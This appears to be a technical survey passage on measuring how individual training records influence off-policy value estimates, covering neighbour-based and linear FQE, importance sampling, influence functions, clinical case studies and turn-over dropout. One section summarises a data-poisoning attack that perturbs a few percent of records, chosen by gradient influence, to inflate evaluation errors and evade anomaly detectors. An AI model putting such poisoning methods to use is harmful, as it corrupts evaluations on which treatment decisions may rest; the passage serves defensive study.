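$$M = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 & 0\\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12\\ 0 & 0 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12\\ 0 & 0 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

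The last two rows of $M'$ are zero because nothing follows the end of an episode. The first row of $\Phi$ is (0.5, 0.5, 0.45, 0.45), and multiplying it by the rewards (0, 0, 1, 0) gives the value 0.45.

Deleting record 3 has no effect through the first route, because record 3 isn't a neighbour of either first step. Both first steps land near it, however, and each contributes 0.9 × 0.5 × (0.5 − 1)/1 = −0.225, so the influence is −0.45 and the estimate falls to zero. With $n$ records at the second state, half with reward 1 and half with reward 0, the estimate is still 0.45, but the effect of deleting one record with reward 1 shrinks quickly as $n$ grows.

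| Records at the second state | Estimate after deletion | Influence | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −0.45 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.40 | −0.05 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.4455 | −0.0045 | 1% |

Each first step has an influence of (0.45 − 0.45)/1 = 0 on the estimate. The policy can't earn any reward without taking such a step, but each one has an identical copy, so removing one leaves the estimate unchanged.

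### Where the neighbour formula is exact

Gottesman and colleagues present their formulas as exact, meaning that they match the result of refitting without the record. Their appendix proves the matrix formula for the values but not the two-route formula for influence. They derive the two-route formula in a few sentences in the main text, and that derivation holds only under a condition they don't state.

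$\Phi$ is computed from the full dataset, but deleting $j$ changes every row of $M'$ in which $j$ appears, and therefore changes $\Phi$. The formula with the old $\Phi$ is still exact if no chain of neighbours, followed forward through the data, comes near $j$ more than once. This is true in the example above, where a chain goes from the first state to the second and stops, but the formula can be wrong when states recur.

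Suppose the data contain $n$ records of a machine that stays in one state. In all but one, the reward is 1 and the machine returns to the same state. In the last, the reward is 0 and the episode ends. If that last record is deleted, the machine never stops in the remaining data, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the estimated value becomes 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, regardless of $n$.

| Records | Estimate from all of them | True influence of the ending record | Influence from the formula |
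|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.91 | +9.09 | +1.65 |
| 10 | 4.74 | +5.26 | +2.77 |
| 100 | 9.08 | +0.92 | +0.84 |

The formula underestimates the influence because $\Phi$ still includes the chance of stopping on every later visit. The error is large when there are few neighbours and shrinks as their number grows. All three scores would still exceed a 5% threshold, so the ending record would be flagged, but the size of its influence would be wrong. Patient data can easily contain such loops, for instance when someone's readings barely change from one hour to the next. Requiring neighbours to come from the same time step rules out the loops but leaves fewer neighbours. An analyst can also keep the loops and correct the formula by solving a set of linear equations, one for each transition that lands near $j$.

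A second problem arises when a transition is the only neighbour of some landing point. The paper gives this case its own term because the divisor $N'_k - 1$ is zero. Gottesman and colleagues write that the value at the landing point drops to zero, so the change should be negative, but the printed term is $+\gamma \Phi_{ik}\, \hat q_j$. The quantity is also slightly off, because the value lost is $q'_k$, which equals the target $y_j$, whereas $\hat q_j$ averages over all the neighbours of $j$. The correct term is $-\gamma \Phi_{ik}\, q'_k$.

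The wrong sign doesn't affect the normalized score when there is only one term, because the score uses the absolute value, but it can distort the score when several terms are added. For example, suppose states are points on a line and $R = 1$. Two first steps with reward 0 start at the same point and land at 0 and 1.2. One stored record starts at 0.9 with reward 1, another starts at 1.5 with reward 0, and both end the episode. Only the first record is near the landing point at 0, but both are near the one at 1.2, so the estimate is 0.9 × (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.675. Deleting the record with reward 1 reduces the estimate to zero, so its normalized score should be 100%. In the printed formula, the two landing points contribute +0.225 and −0.225, which gives a score of zero. Implementations of the method should use the corrected term.

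The convention that a landing point without neighbours has value zero can also distort the estimate. In the hospital data that Gottesman and colleagues analysed, rewards lie between −1 and 0, so zero is the best value a state can have, and a policy that leads beyond the data looks better than it should. To guard against this, they declare that the data can't evaluate the policy if an influential transition lands where there are no neighbours.

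Refitting without each transition would take $N$ runs of FQE. With the formula, computing one individual influence takes roughly constant time, so scoring every transition takes time proportional to $N$ times the number of first steps. FQE itself takes longer, since its running time grows with $N^2$ times the number of rounds.

The computation takes constant time only if few transitions land near any given $j$. Gottesman and colleagues argue that transitions with many such arrivals can be skipped without missing any score above the threshold, because influence shrinks as arrivals grow. The formula doesn't support this, because influence is limited by the number of neighbours at each landing point. Suppose 1,000 first steps lead to a state where only one record has the policy's action, with reward 1. The estimate then depends entirely on that record, but the shortcut would skip it because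 its 1,000 arrivals far exceed the cutoff, which is about 22 at a 5% threshold.

### Linear Q-functions

A linear Q-function describes each state-action pair by a list of $D$ numbers, its features $\psi(s,a)$, and predicts the value as a weighted sum $\psi(s,a)^\top \mathbf w$. Write $\psi_j$ for the features where transition $j$ starts and $\psi'_j$ for those where it lands under the policy. If the repeated regressions of FQE settle, they settle at

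$$\mathbf w = C^{-1} \mathbf b, \qquad C = \sum_j \psi_j (\psi_j - \gamma \psi'_j)^\top, \qquad \mathbf b = \sum_j r_j \psi_j.$$

(In the paper, the definition of $\psi'_j$ already contains the discount factor, and the formulas then apply it again. It belongs there once.)

Deleting transition $j$ subtracts $r_j \psi_j$ from $\mathbf b$ and changes $C$ to $C - \psi_j \psi_j^\top + \gamma \psi_j \psi_j'^\top$. The expensive part of refitting is inverting this new matrix. Each of the two changes is the product of a column and a row, which makes it a rank-one change, and a standard identity, the Sherman–Morrison formula, updates a known inverse after such a change. Gottesman and colleagues apply it twice:

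$$B_j = C^{-1} + \frac{C^{-1}\psi_j \psi_j^\top C^{-1}}{1 - \psi_j^\top C^{-1}\psi_j}, \qquad (C_{-j})^{-1} = B_j - \frac{\gamma\, B_j \psi_j \psi_j'^\top B_j}{1 + \gamma\, \psi_j'^\top B_j \psi_j}.$$

The new weights are $\mathbf w_{-j} = (C_{-j})^{-1}(\mathbf b - r_j \psi_j)$, and the individual influence is $\psi(s_i,a_i)^\top(\mathbf w_{-j} - \mathbf w)$. The appendix proves that the result is exact here, which requires only that the matrices be invertible. States may recur because the update covers every place where $j$ enters the calculation.

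Both changes to $C$ have the same column, $\psi_j$, so a single update can replace the two. Carrying the algebra through leads to a short expression:

$$\mathbf w_{-j} - \mathbf w = -\frac{\delta_j}{1 - h_j}\, C^{-1}\psi_j, \qquad h_j = (\psi_j - \gamma \psi'_j)^\top C^{-1} \psi_j.$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the TD error of transition $j$ under the fitted Q-function. The quantity $h_j$ is the analogue of what statisticians call leverage, which measures how strongly a data point affects its own prediction. If the only feature equals 1 for every transition and every transition ends its episode, $h_j$ is $1/n$ and the expression reduces to the rule for averages.

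The expression also explains why the TD error was a poor guide to influence in the previous section. Each of the thousand similar records in that section has a leverage near 0. A record with few others like it has a leverage near 1, so dividing by $1 - h_j$ can turn a tiny TD error into a large influence. If an action has only one record, that record's TD error and $1 - h_j$ are both 0, and refitting without it has no unique solution.

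Gottesman and colleagues give an upper bound on the order of $N D^3$ operations for all the updates, compared with $N D^2$ for the original evaluation. But the updates need only matrix-vector products, so an implementation that orders the multiplications well should need about $D^2$ operations per transition. The influence analysis then takes about as much computation as the evaluation.

### Whole trajectories

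Importance sampling needs no Q-function. Each stored trajectory receives a weight, the probability of its actions under the policy under evaluation divided by their probability under the policy that collected the data. If $w_n$ is the weight of trajectory $n$, $g_n$ its return and $N$ now the number of trajectories, the ordinary estimate is the average of $w_n g_n$, and the rule for averages gives the influence at once:

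$$I_j = \frac{\hat v - w_j g_j}{N - 1}.$$

A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the total weight $W$ instead of by $N$. Its influence is

$$I_j = \frac{w_j}{W - w_j}\,(\hat v - g_j).$$

Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability at each of two steps, and the new policy always takes the first action. A trajectory that matches the new policy at both steps has weight 1/(½ × ½) = 4, and any other has weight 0. Suppose two of eight trajectories match, with returns of 1 and 0. Both estimators then give a value of 0.5, but they give different influences for some of the trajectories.

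| Trajectory removed | Ordinary importance sampling | Weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| matching, return 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| matching, return 0 | +0.07 | +0.5 |
| not matching | +0.07 | 0 |

Six of the eight trajectories do not match the new policy, but deleting any of them raises the ordinary estimate because it makes the divisor smaller. The weighted estimator ignores them and gives the matching trajectory with return 0 much more influence. An influence score therefore depends on both the dataset and the estimator. Weights can also grow exponentially with trajectory length. If the example had twenty steps, a matching trajectory would have a weight of about a million.

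Each score takes constant time to compute once the analyst has stored the estimate and the total weight. Gottesman and colleagues give similar formulas for estimators that weight each reward separately and for doubly robust estimators, which combine importance weights with a Q-function.

These formulas are exact only if the old policy's probabilities are known and the Q-function inside a doubly robust estimator comes from other data. If an analyst estimates either from the same trajectories, deleting one trajectory changes the weights or Q-values of all the others, and the formulas omit this change. Hospital records rarely include the probability that a doctor would have chosen each treatment, so the first condition often fails in practice.

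### Influence functions for models without a closed form

Such algebra isn't possible for neural networks. The usual substitute is an influence function, a tool from robust statistics, which studies how small changes in data affect estimates. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces it to work by Hampel in 1974. Koh and Liang brought it into modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). They ask how the fitted parameters $\hat\theta$ would change if a training example $z$ were given slightly more or less weight, rather than deleted.

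Suppose $\hat\theta$ minimizes the average loss over $n$ examples, and add $\epsilon$ times the loss on $z$. At the new minimum, the total gradient must again be zero. For a small $\epsilon$, a first-order expansion turns this condition into

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Deleting $z$ amounts to $\epsilon = -1/n$. To first order, the influence of $z$ on any smooth quantity $f(\hat\theta)$, such as the loss on a test example, is then

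$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac1n\, \nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Koh and Liang report the derivative itself, which has the opposite sign and lacks the factor $1/n$. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues also note this difference in sign in *Under the Influence* (2026).

In the example with the second state, if the value is a single parameter fitted by squared error, the formula gives an influence of −0.45/$n$ for deleting one reward of 1, while the exact answer is −0.45/($n$ − 1). The approximation's magnitude is therefore 1% too small with 100 records, 10% too small with ten, and 50% too small with two. It is least accurate for isolated records, which analysts most want to find. For squared losses, a full Newton step removes this error by using the curvature of only the remaining data. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) notes that statisticians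 have studied such steps since at least 1981.

FQE poses a further difficulty because its targets contain its own earlier estimates. Applying the influence function only to the last regression, with the targets held fixed, would cover the first of the two routes but miss the second. In the example, the computed influence of the record with reward 1 on the policy's value would then be zero for any $n$.

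Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, avoid this with a loss that contains the next-step value, so the derivative runs through both places where the parameters appear. For importance sampling, they also treat the old policy as something the analyst estimates from the data, which captures the effect that the exact trajectory formulas omit. To find the small changes to the data that distort an estimate the most, they computed the derivative of the estimated value with respect to each record, summed these derivatives as a first-order approximation, and altered the most influential records. Changing 3% to 5% of the observed states produced errors of more than 340% on simulated HIV treatment and 100% on MountainCar, a simple control task. First-order scores can therefore identify highly influential records even where the size of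 the scores is unreliable.

The approximation has the large advantage of applying to any model with smooth losses. A network with $p$ parameters has a $p \times p$ Hessian, which is far too large to invert directly. Koh and Liang instead solve for the vector $H^{-1}\nabla f$ using only Hessian-vector products, then take its dot product with the gradient of each training example's loss. One solution therefore gives the influence of every training example on the chosen quantity $f$.

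"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" compares the predicted change in test loss from removing a training example with the change after actual retraining. For logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, the two matched closely for the 500 most influential of 55,000 examples. The paper also tests a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that hadn't finished converging. Its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, which break the derivation, so the paper adds 0.01 to the diagonal, a fix called damping. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 across the 100 most influential examples. Retraining started from the already trained parameters, which probably makes agreement easier than training from scratch.

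*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that influence estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks but often wrong in very deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. Depth, width and the choice of test example all strongly affected accuracy. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), current methods replace the Hessian with a damped approximation that always has an inverse, and use whatever parameters training ended with. Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that these changes move the result away from the leave-one-out effect it is meant to estimate. They add that this effect varies a lot between retrainings of the same network.

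A Q-network in a replay agent is even further from the assumptions, because its targets move during training and it stops after a set number of updates, whether or not it has converged. An analyst could keep part of the exact method by freezing every layer except the last. Koh and Liang did something similar with an image classifier, which reduces the problem to logistic regression on the features from the frozen layers. For a Q-network, the outputs of the frozen layers would be $\psi(s,a)$, and the linear formulas would give the exact influence of each transition on a refit of the last layer, but not its influence on the features.

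## What the influence scores showed on simulated and hospital data

Gottesman and colleagues designed their scores for places such as hospitals, where it could be dangerous to check an estimate by trying the policy on patients. A doctor can't review thousands of records but can review the few that the scores identify as affecting the estimate most. The researchers tested the scores on simulated cancer patients and on records from an intensive care unit.

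### From scores to a decision

The analyst flags every transition whose normalized score exceeds the 5% threshold. The next step depends on what the flags contain:

- If there are no flags, the estimate appears reliable. Gottesman and colleagues stress that it could still be wrong in ways that deletion doesn't reveal.
- If a flagged transition lands where there are no neighbours, the analyst rejects the evaluation without consulting an expert. The data then contain no case of the policy's next action in a similar state.
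- Otherwise, an expert judges whether each flagged transition is representative, meaning that the action would usually lead from that state to that next state. If one is not, the analyst can declare the estimate unreliable, delete the record and recompute, or limit the conclusion to starting states that don't depend on it.

Deleting the record is the riskiest of these options. The record may show a severe reaction that affects one patient in a hundred, and removing it would make the treatment look safer than it is. The expert therefore has to decide whether a strange record is an error or a rare event.

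The rejection rule works only for estimators that average over neighbours. A linear Q-function or a neural network gives a value for every state and action, however far they are from the data, so its output doesn't show where the data run out. *RoboFQE* (2026), which applies fitted Q-evaluation to robot policies that act on images, warns that the Q-function's predictions have no guarantee for actions that rarely appear in the data.

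To save the expert's time, Gottesman and colleagues show only one member of an influential sequence. Suppose one patient's records A, B and C, in that order, are the only route to a reward of 1, and every first step in the data leads to a state near A. Deleting C removes the reward. Deleting B leaves no record near the state A leads to, so that state's value drops to zero. Deleting A does the same to the states that the first steps lead to. Deleting any one of the three therefore lowers the estimate from 1 to 0, as deleting all three would, so one record is enough to show how much the estimate depends on the sequence.

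One record may not be enough to find a mistake, though. If C contains a mistyped reading, a doctor who sees only A will probably approve it. Gottesman and colleagues reduce this risk by also showing the steps before and after the flagged one.

Gottesman and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier one for choosing cases to review. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, used a causal model to predict how each recorded episode would have gone under the new policy, then picked the episodes where the predicted reward differed most from the recorded one. Gottesman and colleagues object that this doesn't tell the expert which part of an episode to look at.

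### Simulated cancer patients

Before using patient data, Gottesman and colleagues checked that the scores behave sensibly in a simple navigation task with 200 randomly generated datasets. They removed most of the transitions from two regions. In the region on the way to the rewards, the remaining transitions had much higher influence than those in a well-covered region, but in the region that led to no reward, influence stayed extremely low. The expert saves time by not reviewing transitions with low influence, but this also means that nobody checks a thinly covered region whose rewards happen to be missing from the data.

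The cancer simulator describes a patient by four quantities related to tumour growth. Each month, the doctor either gives chemotherapy or doesn't. The policy under evaluation gives it for 15 months and then none through month 30. The data came from a policy that followed this plan 70% of the time and chose at random otherwise. A random choice matches the plan half the time, so under 1% of simulated patients would have followed it for all 30 months. Fitted Q-evaluation can still use the other patients because it joins transitions from different people.

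| Dataset | Error of the estimate | Flagged transitions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample data, predictable responses | under 1% | none | reliable |
| Less data, predictable responses | 38% | a sequence that ends without neighbours | rejected without an expert |
| Somewhat random responses | 8% | several, all on the expected course of treatment | an expert would approve |
| Responses with extreme outliers | 23% | some that start near the expected course and then leave it sharply | an expert would reject |

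The conclusions fit the errors in all four datasets. In the last two, the scores alone were not enough to tell the better estimate from the worse one, because both had flags. The two differed in whether the flagged patients looked typical.

However, no doctor reviewed the simulated cases. Gottesman and colleagues themselves describe what a clinician would conclude, and they could see the expected course of treatment, which a clinician with real data could not. They also present four selected datasets rather than results across many random ones, so the experiment shows that the procedure can work but not how often it misses problems or raises false alarms.

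Gottesman and colleagues also scored whole trajectories from one cancer dataset using ordinary importance sampling, weighted importance sampling and a per-decision version, which weights each reward only by the actions taken up to that point. The distribution of scores looked different for each estimator, and so did the list of the five most influential trajectories.

Influence depends on the estimator as well as the data, as in the eight-trajectory example in the previous section. A doctor who has approved the records flagged under one estimator has therefore not approved the estimate from another, so an analyst who changes the estimator needs a new list of flagged records for the doctor to review.

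### Low blood pressure in intensive care

Gottesman and colleagues took their hospital data from MIMIC-III, a public database of about 60,000 intensive care admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They selected adults with repeated low blood pressure and kept the first 48 hours of each stay. They used 346 stays to build a policy and another 346, with 6,863 transitions, to evaluate it.

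Each state has 29 variables, including blood pressure, urine output and a score for consciousness. The 16 actions combine four dose levels of intravenous fluid with four of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward is 0 when the next blood pressure is at least 65 mmHg and falls to −1 at 40 mmHg, with an allowance for patients who produce enough urine. In each state, the policy takes the most common action among the 50 most similar states in the first group, so it recommends what doctors usually do.

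The method flagged six transitions, fewer than one in a thousand. An intensive care specialist who worked with the team examined them, and Gottesman and colleagues discuss two in detail.

The first transition had an influence of 29% of the estimate. The patient's blood pressure dropped sharply, but no treatment was given. Before and after the drop, the patient was alert, with stable blood pressure and normal urine output. The specialist concluded that the reading was either a measurement error or a brief, clinically unimportant dip. When the team replaced it with the most recent normal value, 80 mmHg, and reran the evaluation, the method no longer flagged the transition.

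The way the team prepared the data probably made such errors more damaging. Each state holds the lowest blood pressure since the last action, so one false low reading overrides any number of normal ones. The reward for the preceding transition also depends on that same lowest reading.

In the second transition, the patient's consciousness score fell suddenly and blood pressure worsened, but treatment began only at the following step. The specialist attributed the delay to a wrong time stamp. The team moved two fluid treatments one step earlier, and this flag also disappeared.

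If a flag disappears after a correction, the estimate no longer depends heavily on that record, but it may not be closer to the truth, which nobody knows for this policy. Gottesman and colleagues don't report the estimate before and after each correction. The 29% is the effect of deleting the record, and correcting it may have had a different effect. In the second case, if the staff did treat the patient late, the correction removed a real delay from the data.

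The other evidence from the study is thin. The remaining four flags, two of them from the same patient, appear in an appendix without a verdict. Only one specialist judged the records, and that specialist had also advised on preparing the data and measuring similarity between patients. The specialist saw only flagged records, so it is unclear whether they would have found as many faults in unflagged ones.

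The similarity measure determines who counts as a neighbour. Gottesman and colleagues gave blood pressure a weight of 15 and creatinine, a measure of kidney function, a weight of 3, and they used one radius for all patients. They show results only for this setting. Other reasonable choices would change the number of neighbours and could change the flags.

The 5% threshold is also a problem because the score divides by the estimate. Suppose the estimated value is −0.2 and deleting a record changes it to −0.15, which gives a score of 25%. If every patient received one extra point, the estimate would be 0.8 and the same record would score about 6%, although no comparison between policies would change. In the intensive care data the best possible value is 0, so a good policy's estimate is close to zero and its records reach the threshold easily.

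Near-identical records can also mask each other's influence, and a faulty monitor might produce several low readings in a row from the same patient. The method should therefore be better at finding single glitches than lasting faults, which may do more harm.

Deleting records in groups would still miss some errors. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning*, a study of sepsis treatment, describes a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Doctors almost always treat such patients, so importance sampling gives the trajectories of those who died a weight near zero. Most of the negative rewards then disappear from the estimate, and a terrible policy appears excellent. Removing those trajectories would barely change the estimate, because they already have almost no weight in it.

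### How far altered records can move an estimate

Lobo and colleagues first published their poisoning attack in 2022. In their main experiments with it, they changed the states in 5% of the transitions, moving each state by at most a set fraction of the typical distance between two states in the data. The table gives the resulting errors on the simulated HIV task when the limit was half that distance. The columns differ in how often the policy that collected the data acted at random.

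| Estimator | Error, 5% random actions | Error, 25% random actions |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual minimization | 334% | 427% |
| Weighted doubly robust | 118% | 1,489% |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Consistent weighted per-decision importance sampling | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.006% | 0% |

Bellman residual minimization fits a linear Q-function by minimizing the squared TD errors. An attacker can exploit both the Q-function and the importance weights in the weighted doubly robust estimator.

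The weighted estimators at the bottom of the table are vulnerable to the attack in some domains. The 100% error on MountainCar mentioned earlier came from weighted importance sampling, while Bellman residual minimization was off by less than 0.1% there, the reverse of the HIV result. The attack caused much smaller errors on the cancer simulator, at most about 10%.

The HIV data contain 1,000 trajectories of 50 steps, so 5% is 2,500 transitions. If each of these contributed equally to the 334% error, it would account for about 0.13%, far below the 5% threshold for flagging. The comparison is rough, because altering a record differs from deleting it and the effects need not add up. Still, it suggests that the procedure could flag nothing in a dataset even though changes to a small share of the records could overturn the estimate.

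Random changes to randomly chosen records caused no significant error, so the size of the changes alone doesn't explain the damage. Lobo and colleagues also moved randomly chosen records in the most harmful direction. This usually did less harm than choosing the records by influence, but the difference was very small on the HIV and cancer tasks. Lobo and colleagues suggest that all records in those tasks have similar influence. The large HIV errors are therefore better evidence that many small, coordinated errors are dangerous than that a few records control the estimate.

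Altered records were also hard to spot. For the weighted doubly robust estimator, Isolation Forest, a standard anomaly detector, found 47% of the altered HIV records and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered ones. In a grid-world task, it found all the altered records but also flagged 90% of the unaltered ones. A second detector found no more than 8% of the altered records in any of the three tasks. A doctor looking for implausible records might also miss many of the altered ones, since the attack keeps each change small.

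### Scoring demonstrations by a robot's results

More recent work in robotics measures how training data affect a policy's actual results, so it needs no off-policy estimate. *CUPID* (2025) studies robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations. Engineers run the trained policy several times and use the results to estimate each demonstration's influence on the expected return. They can then remove harmful demonstrations or choose the most useful new ones. On RoboMimic, a simulated benchmark, policies trained on less than a third of the data reached state-of-the-art performance. *ATHENA* (2026) applies the same idea to $\pi_0$, a large model that controls robots from images and instructions, and gives each test run a return of either 1 or −1.

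A hospital can't use this approach because it requires running the policy. Noise in the test runs also affects the scores. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which includes CUPID as a chapter, reports stable performance across the settings tested but warns that the scores can vary widely with few runs. Both methods also have the weaknesses of first-order influence functions in deep networks.

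## How turn-over dropout estimates influence without retraining

Influence functions take a trained network and approximate how it would differ if one record had been missing from training. Turn-over dropout (ToD) must instead be applied from the start of training. Each record trains only part of the network, so the rest can later stand in for a network trained without that record. Kobayashi, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) proposed ToD for text and image classifiers in *Efficient Estimation of Influence of a Training Instance*, and Hiraoka and colleagues adapted it to agents with replay buffers.

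### One fixed mask per example

Ordinary dropout is a common way to reduce overfitting. At each update, it switches off a random part of the network and adjusts only the rest. Because that part changes every time, each example eventually trains every parameter.

With turn-over dropout, an example $z$ keeps the same pattern, its mask $m(z)$, for the whole of training. If the mask switches off half the parameters, $z$ only ever adjusts the other half. Reversing the pattern after training gives the flipped mask $\tilde m(z)$, which switches on exactly the parameters that $z$ never adjusted. Kobayashi and colleagues estimate the influence of $z$ on the loss for some target example as

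$$\hat I(z) = L\big(f^{\tilde m(z)}, z_{\text{target}}\big) - L\big(f^{m(z)}, z_{\text{target}}\big),$$

where $f^{m}$ is the network with mask $m$ applied. The flipped-mask network stands in for one trained without $z$, and the masked network for one trained with it.

Turn-over dropout can score every training example with one trained network. Each score takes two forward passes and no derivatives. With BERT, a language model, Kobayashi and colleagues estimated the influence of 10,000 training examples on one other example in 35 seconds. Another team had reported that influence functions took ten minutes on the same data and type of graphics card.

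Storing a separate mask for every example would take a lot of memory, so the program recreates each mask from a random seed whenever it needs it. If even that takes too much memory, it can combine masks from a small stored set. From 1,000 stored masks, it can make almost 500,000 different pairs, keeping only the parameters that both masks keep. Each stored mask must then keep about 71% of the parameters, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about a half. (The formula in the paper gives 29%, which is the share to drop.)

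### Tests on text and images

Kobayashi and colleagues tested two classifiers. The first used BERT to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. They froze BERT's own parameters, trained small added modules, and masked only those modules and the output layer. The second was VGGNet19, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The masks reduced accuracy for both classifiers, though negligibly for one.

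| Model and training data | Accuracy without ToD | Accuracy with ToD |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, 5,000 sentences | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| BERT, 20,000 sentences | 90.5% | 90.2% |
| VGGNet19, 50,000 images | 92.0% | 86.2% |
| VGGNet19, with ordinary dropout added to ToD | 92.0% | 91.3% |

Masking every layer made both networks unstable to train. For VGGNet19, Kobayashi and colleagues masked only the layers after the eleventh, so every image still trained the early layers. They acknowledge that an image's influence can leak through those layers, but expect the effect to be small because early layers learn general image statistics rather than individual pictures. *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation* (2021) later applied the masks to all layers and used the resulting network as a proxy for studying memorization.

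The best evidence for the idea is BERT's loss during training. A network that has memorized its training examples has a lower loss on them than on new ones, and BERT showed this pattern when it processed each training example with that example's own mask. With the flipped masks, its loss on the training examples stayed close to its loss on test data, as it would for a network that had never seen them.

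Kobayashi and colleagues also used the scores to clean a dataset. They trained BERT on film reviews, scored each training example by its average influence on 200 electronics reviews, and removed the 1% with the most harmful scores. New networks trained on the rest, without ToD, reached 78.3% on 1,800 other electronics reviews, compared with 77.0% for networks trained on all the data and 76.8% after removing a random 1%. These are averages of four runs. The gain is modest, since the two comparison results each varied by about one point between runs.

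Other tests checked whether the scores were sensible. Most training examples had a positive influence on their own loss, as expected. In a small language model trained on Wikipedia text, surnames in the cast list of a play had some of the highest self-influence. These surnames and the first names before them are rare, so the model could hardly have learned them from anywhere else.

These tests show that the flipped-mask network has not memorized the example and that the scores can be useful. None of them compares a score with the result of retraining without that example, so they don't show how close the scores are to the leave-one-out influence.

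### Masks in a replay agent

Hiraoka and colleagues call their version policy iteration with turn-over dropout, or PIToD. Policy iteration means updating the Q-function and the policy in turn, as actor-critic agents do. Each experience $e_i$ receives an identifier $i$ when the agent stores it. The identifier determines a mask $\mathbf m_i$ of zeros and ones, and the flipped mask is $\mathbf w_i = 1 - \mathbf m_i$. The loop then runs as follows:

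1. Take an action with the whole policy, without a mask, and store the experience with its identifier.
2. Draw a batch from the buffer, and run each experience through the networks under its own mask.
3. Compute the target $y_i = r + \gamma\, \bar Q_{\mathbf m_i}(s',a')$, where the masked policy $\pi_{\mathbf m_i}$ picks $a'$ in $s'$, and adjust the Q-function to bring $Q_{\mathbf m_i}(s,a)$ closer to $y_i$.
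4. Adjust the policy so that the action it picks in $s$ under the mask gets a higher value from $Q_{\mathbf m_i}$.
5. At regular intervals, score the experiences in the buffer.

Here $\bar Q$ is the target Q-function, and the subscript $\mathbf m_i$ marks a network with that mask applied. The mask applies to every part of the update, including the target Q-function and the policy that picks the next action $a'$. A classifier's targets are fixed labels, so they need no mask.

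Hiraoka and colleagues give two ways to compute a score. The full comparison sets the flipped-mask networks against the whole ones, and the masked comparison sets them against the networks under the experience's own mask:

$$\text{full: } L(Q_{\mathbf w_i}, \pi_{\mathbf w_i}) - L(Q, \pi), \qquad \text{masked: } L(Q_{\mathbf w_i}, \pi_{\mathbf w_i}) - L(Q_{\mathbf m_i}, \pi_{\mathbf m_i}).$$

They use the masked comparison for self-influence and the full one for returns and for errors in the Q-function. They say the masked comparison makes the experience's influence stand out more. For a Q-value, the masked comparison is exactly twice the full one if the network's output is the average of its active parts and the mask switches off exactly half of them. This is because the whole network's output is then midway between the masked and flipped outputs. The relation isn't this simple for a squared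 error or a return.

Kobayashi and colleagues had already noted a weakness in each comparison for classifiers. A masked network may be biased towards the peculiarities of its own example, while the whole network has more capacity than the flipped half. They also tried the comparison using the whole network and found no large improvement.

The difference in capacity matters most when the measure is performance. Half a network usually performs differently from the whole one, even when the mask belongs to no stored experience. Comparing the two therefore mixes the influence of the experience with the effect of halving the network. An analyst could measure the halving effect by scoring random masks that belong to no stored experience and treating the spread of those scores as the noise level. Hiraoka and colleagues don't report such a control.

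### Twenty blocks and groups of 5,000

In their 2023 version, Hiraoka and colleagues gave each experience its own mask over individual units of the network. Masking half the units made the agents learn worse. They tested keeping 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the units, and keeping fewer units lowered returns. They chose to keep 90% and added layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard size.

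Keeping 90% of the units protects the agent's performance, but the flipped mask then keeps only 10%, and a network that small is a poor substitute for an agent trained without the experience. The later version therefore goes back to masking half the units and limits the damage to performance in another way.

The policy and each Q-function consist of 20 small networks, called blocks, and a mask switches whole blocks on or off. Every block has two hidden layers of 128 units, with layer normalization after each. Hiraoka and colleagues compared masking individual parameters with masking blocks, each with and without layer normalization, on four simulated robots. Masking blocks with layer normalization gave the highest returns on every robot.

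The underlying agent is SAC. It has two Q-functions, uses the lower of their estimates in the target, and adds a bonus that keeps the policy somewhat random. The target for experience $e_i$ becomes

$$y_i = r + \gamma\,(q_i + b_i), \qquad b_i = -\alpha \log \pi_{\mathbf m_i}(a' \mid s'),$$

where $q_i$ is the lower of the two masked target Q-functions' estimates for $(s', a')$, $b_i$ is the bonus, and $\alpha$ sets its size. The agent makes four updates per new experience on batches of 256, so a given block learns from about 128 experiences in each batch.

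The later version also estimates the influence of groups of experiences instead of single ones. In preliminary experiments, one experience had a negligible influence on performance, so Hiraoka and colleagues assign one mask to every 5,000 consecutive experiences. Three of the robots train for 1.5 million steps, which makes 300 groups each. The fourth, a one-legged hopper, trains for 625,000 steps, which makes 125 groups.

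Twenty blocks would in any case have been too few to score every experience separately. They allow 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, different masks, but the longer runs have 1.5 million experiences, so some must share a mask. Experiences with the same mask always get the same return score, whatever they contain.

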